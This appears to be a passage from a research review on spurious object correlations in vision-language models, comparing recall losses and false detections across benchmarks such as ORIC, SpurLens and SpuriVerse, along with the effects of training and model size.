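In percentage points, neither the change in recall nor the change in false detections is consistently larger. Replacing an object in *Causal-HalBench* usually reduced recall more than it reduced false detections, which suggests that absence mattered more. In *ORIC*, false detections rose more than recall fell for three of the four models in the table. SpurLens's results on COCO are mixed, and chance inflates its recall gaps.

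The presence of a companion object has a larger relative effect than its absence. In the SpurLens tests on COCO, its presence made false detections five to nine times as common, while its absence made misses about two to four times as common. False detections start from a much lower rate, so a similar change in percentage points is a larger relative increase.

These recall gaps are much smaller than the 45 points for rackets and people in the COCO classifier, but that doesn't show that the newer models are more robust, because the racket figure describes one extreme pair and the newer figures are averages over many objects. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of model on the same photographs of rackets with and without people.

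Training may reduce false detections more easily than misses. Training Qwen3-VL on 600 questions like those in *ORIC* cut its false detections from 15.3% to 10.2%, but raised its recall of unexpected objects only from 74.6% to 75.9%. Similarly, SPIRE's repair of the COCO classifier shrank the hallucination gap by twice as much as the recall gap.

Larger models are not reliably better. Llama-3.2-90B did worse than the 11B version on SpuriVerse's misleading pictures but better on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL had almost the same accuracy on the misleading pictures with 7 billion parameters as with 32 billion. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-VL missed more of the inserted objects than the older LLaVA-NeXT. But Qwen2.5-VL also missed more objects in the unedited photographs, and its recall fell the least when a companion object was removed.

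The *ORIC* results suggest some progress between generations. LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 all had an accuracy of 88–89% on POPE. On *ORIC*, the older LLaVA-v1.6 fell almost 14 points to 74.6%, while the newer GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL fell 8 to 10 points, to 78.8% and 79.6%. None of these studies reports error rates for a model released in 2026.
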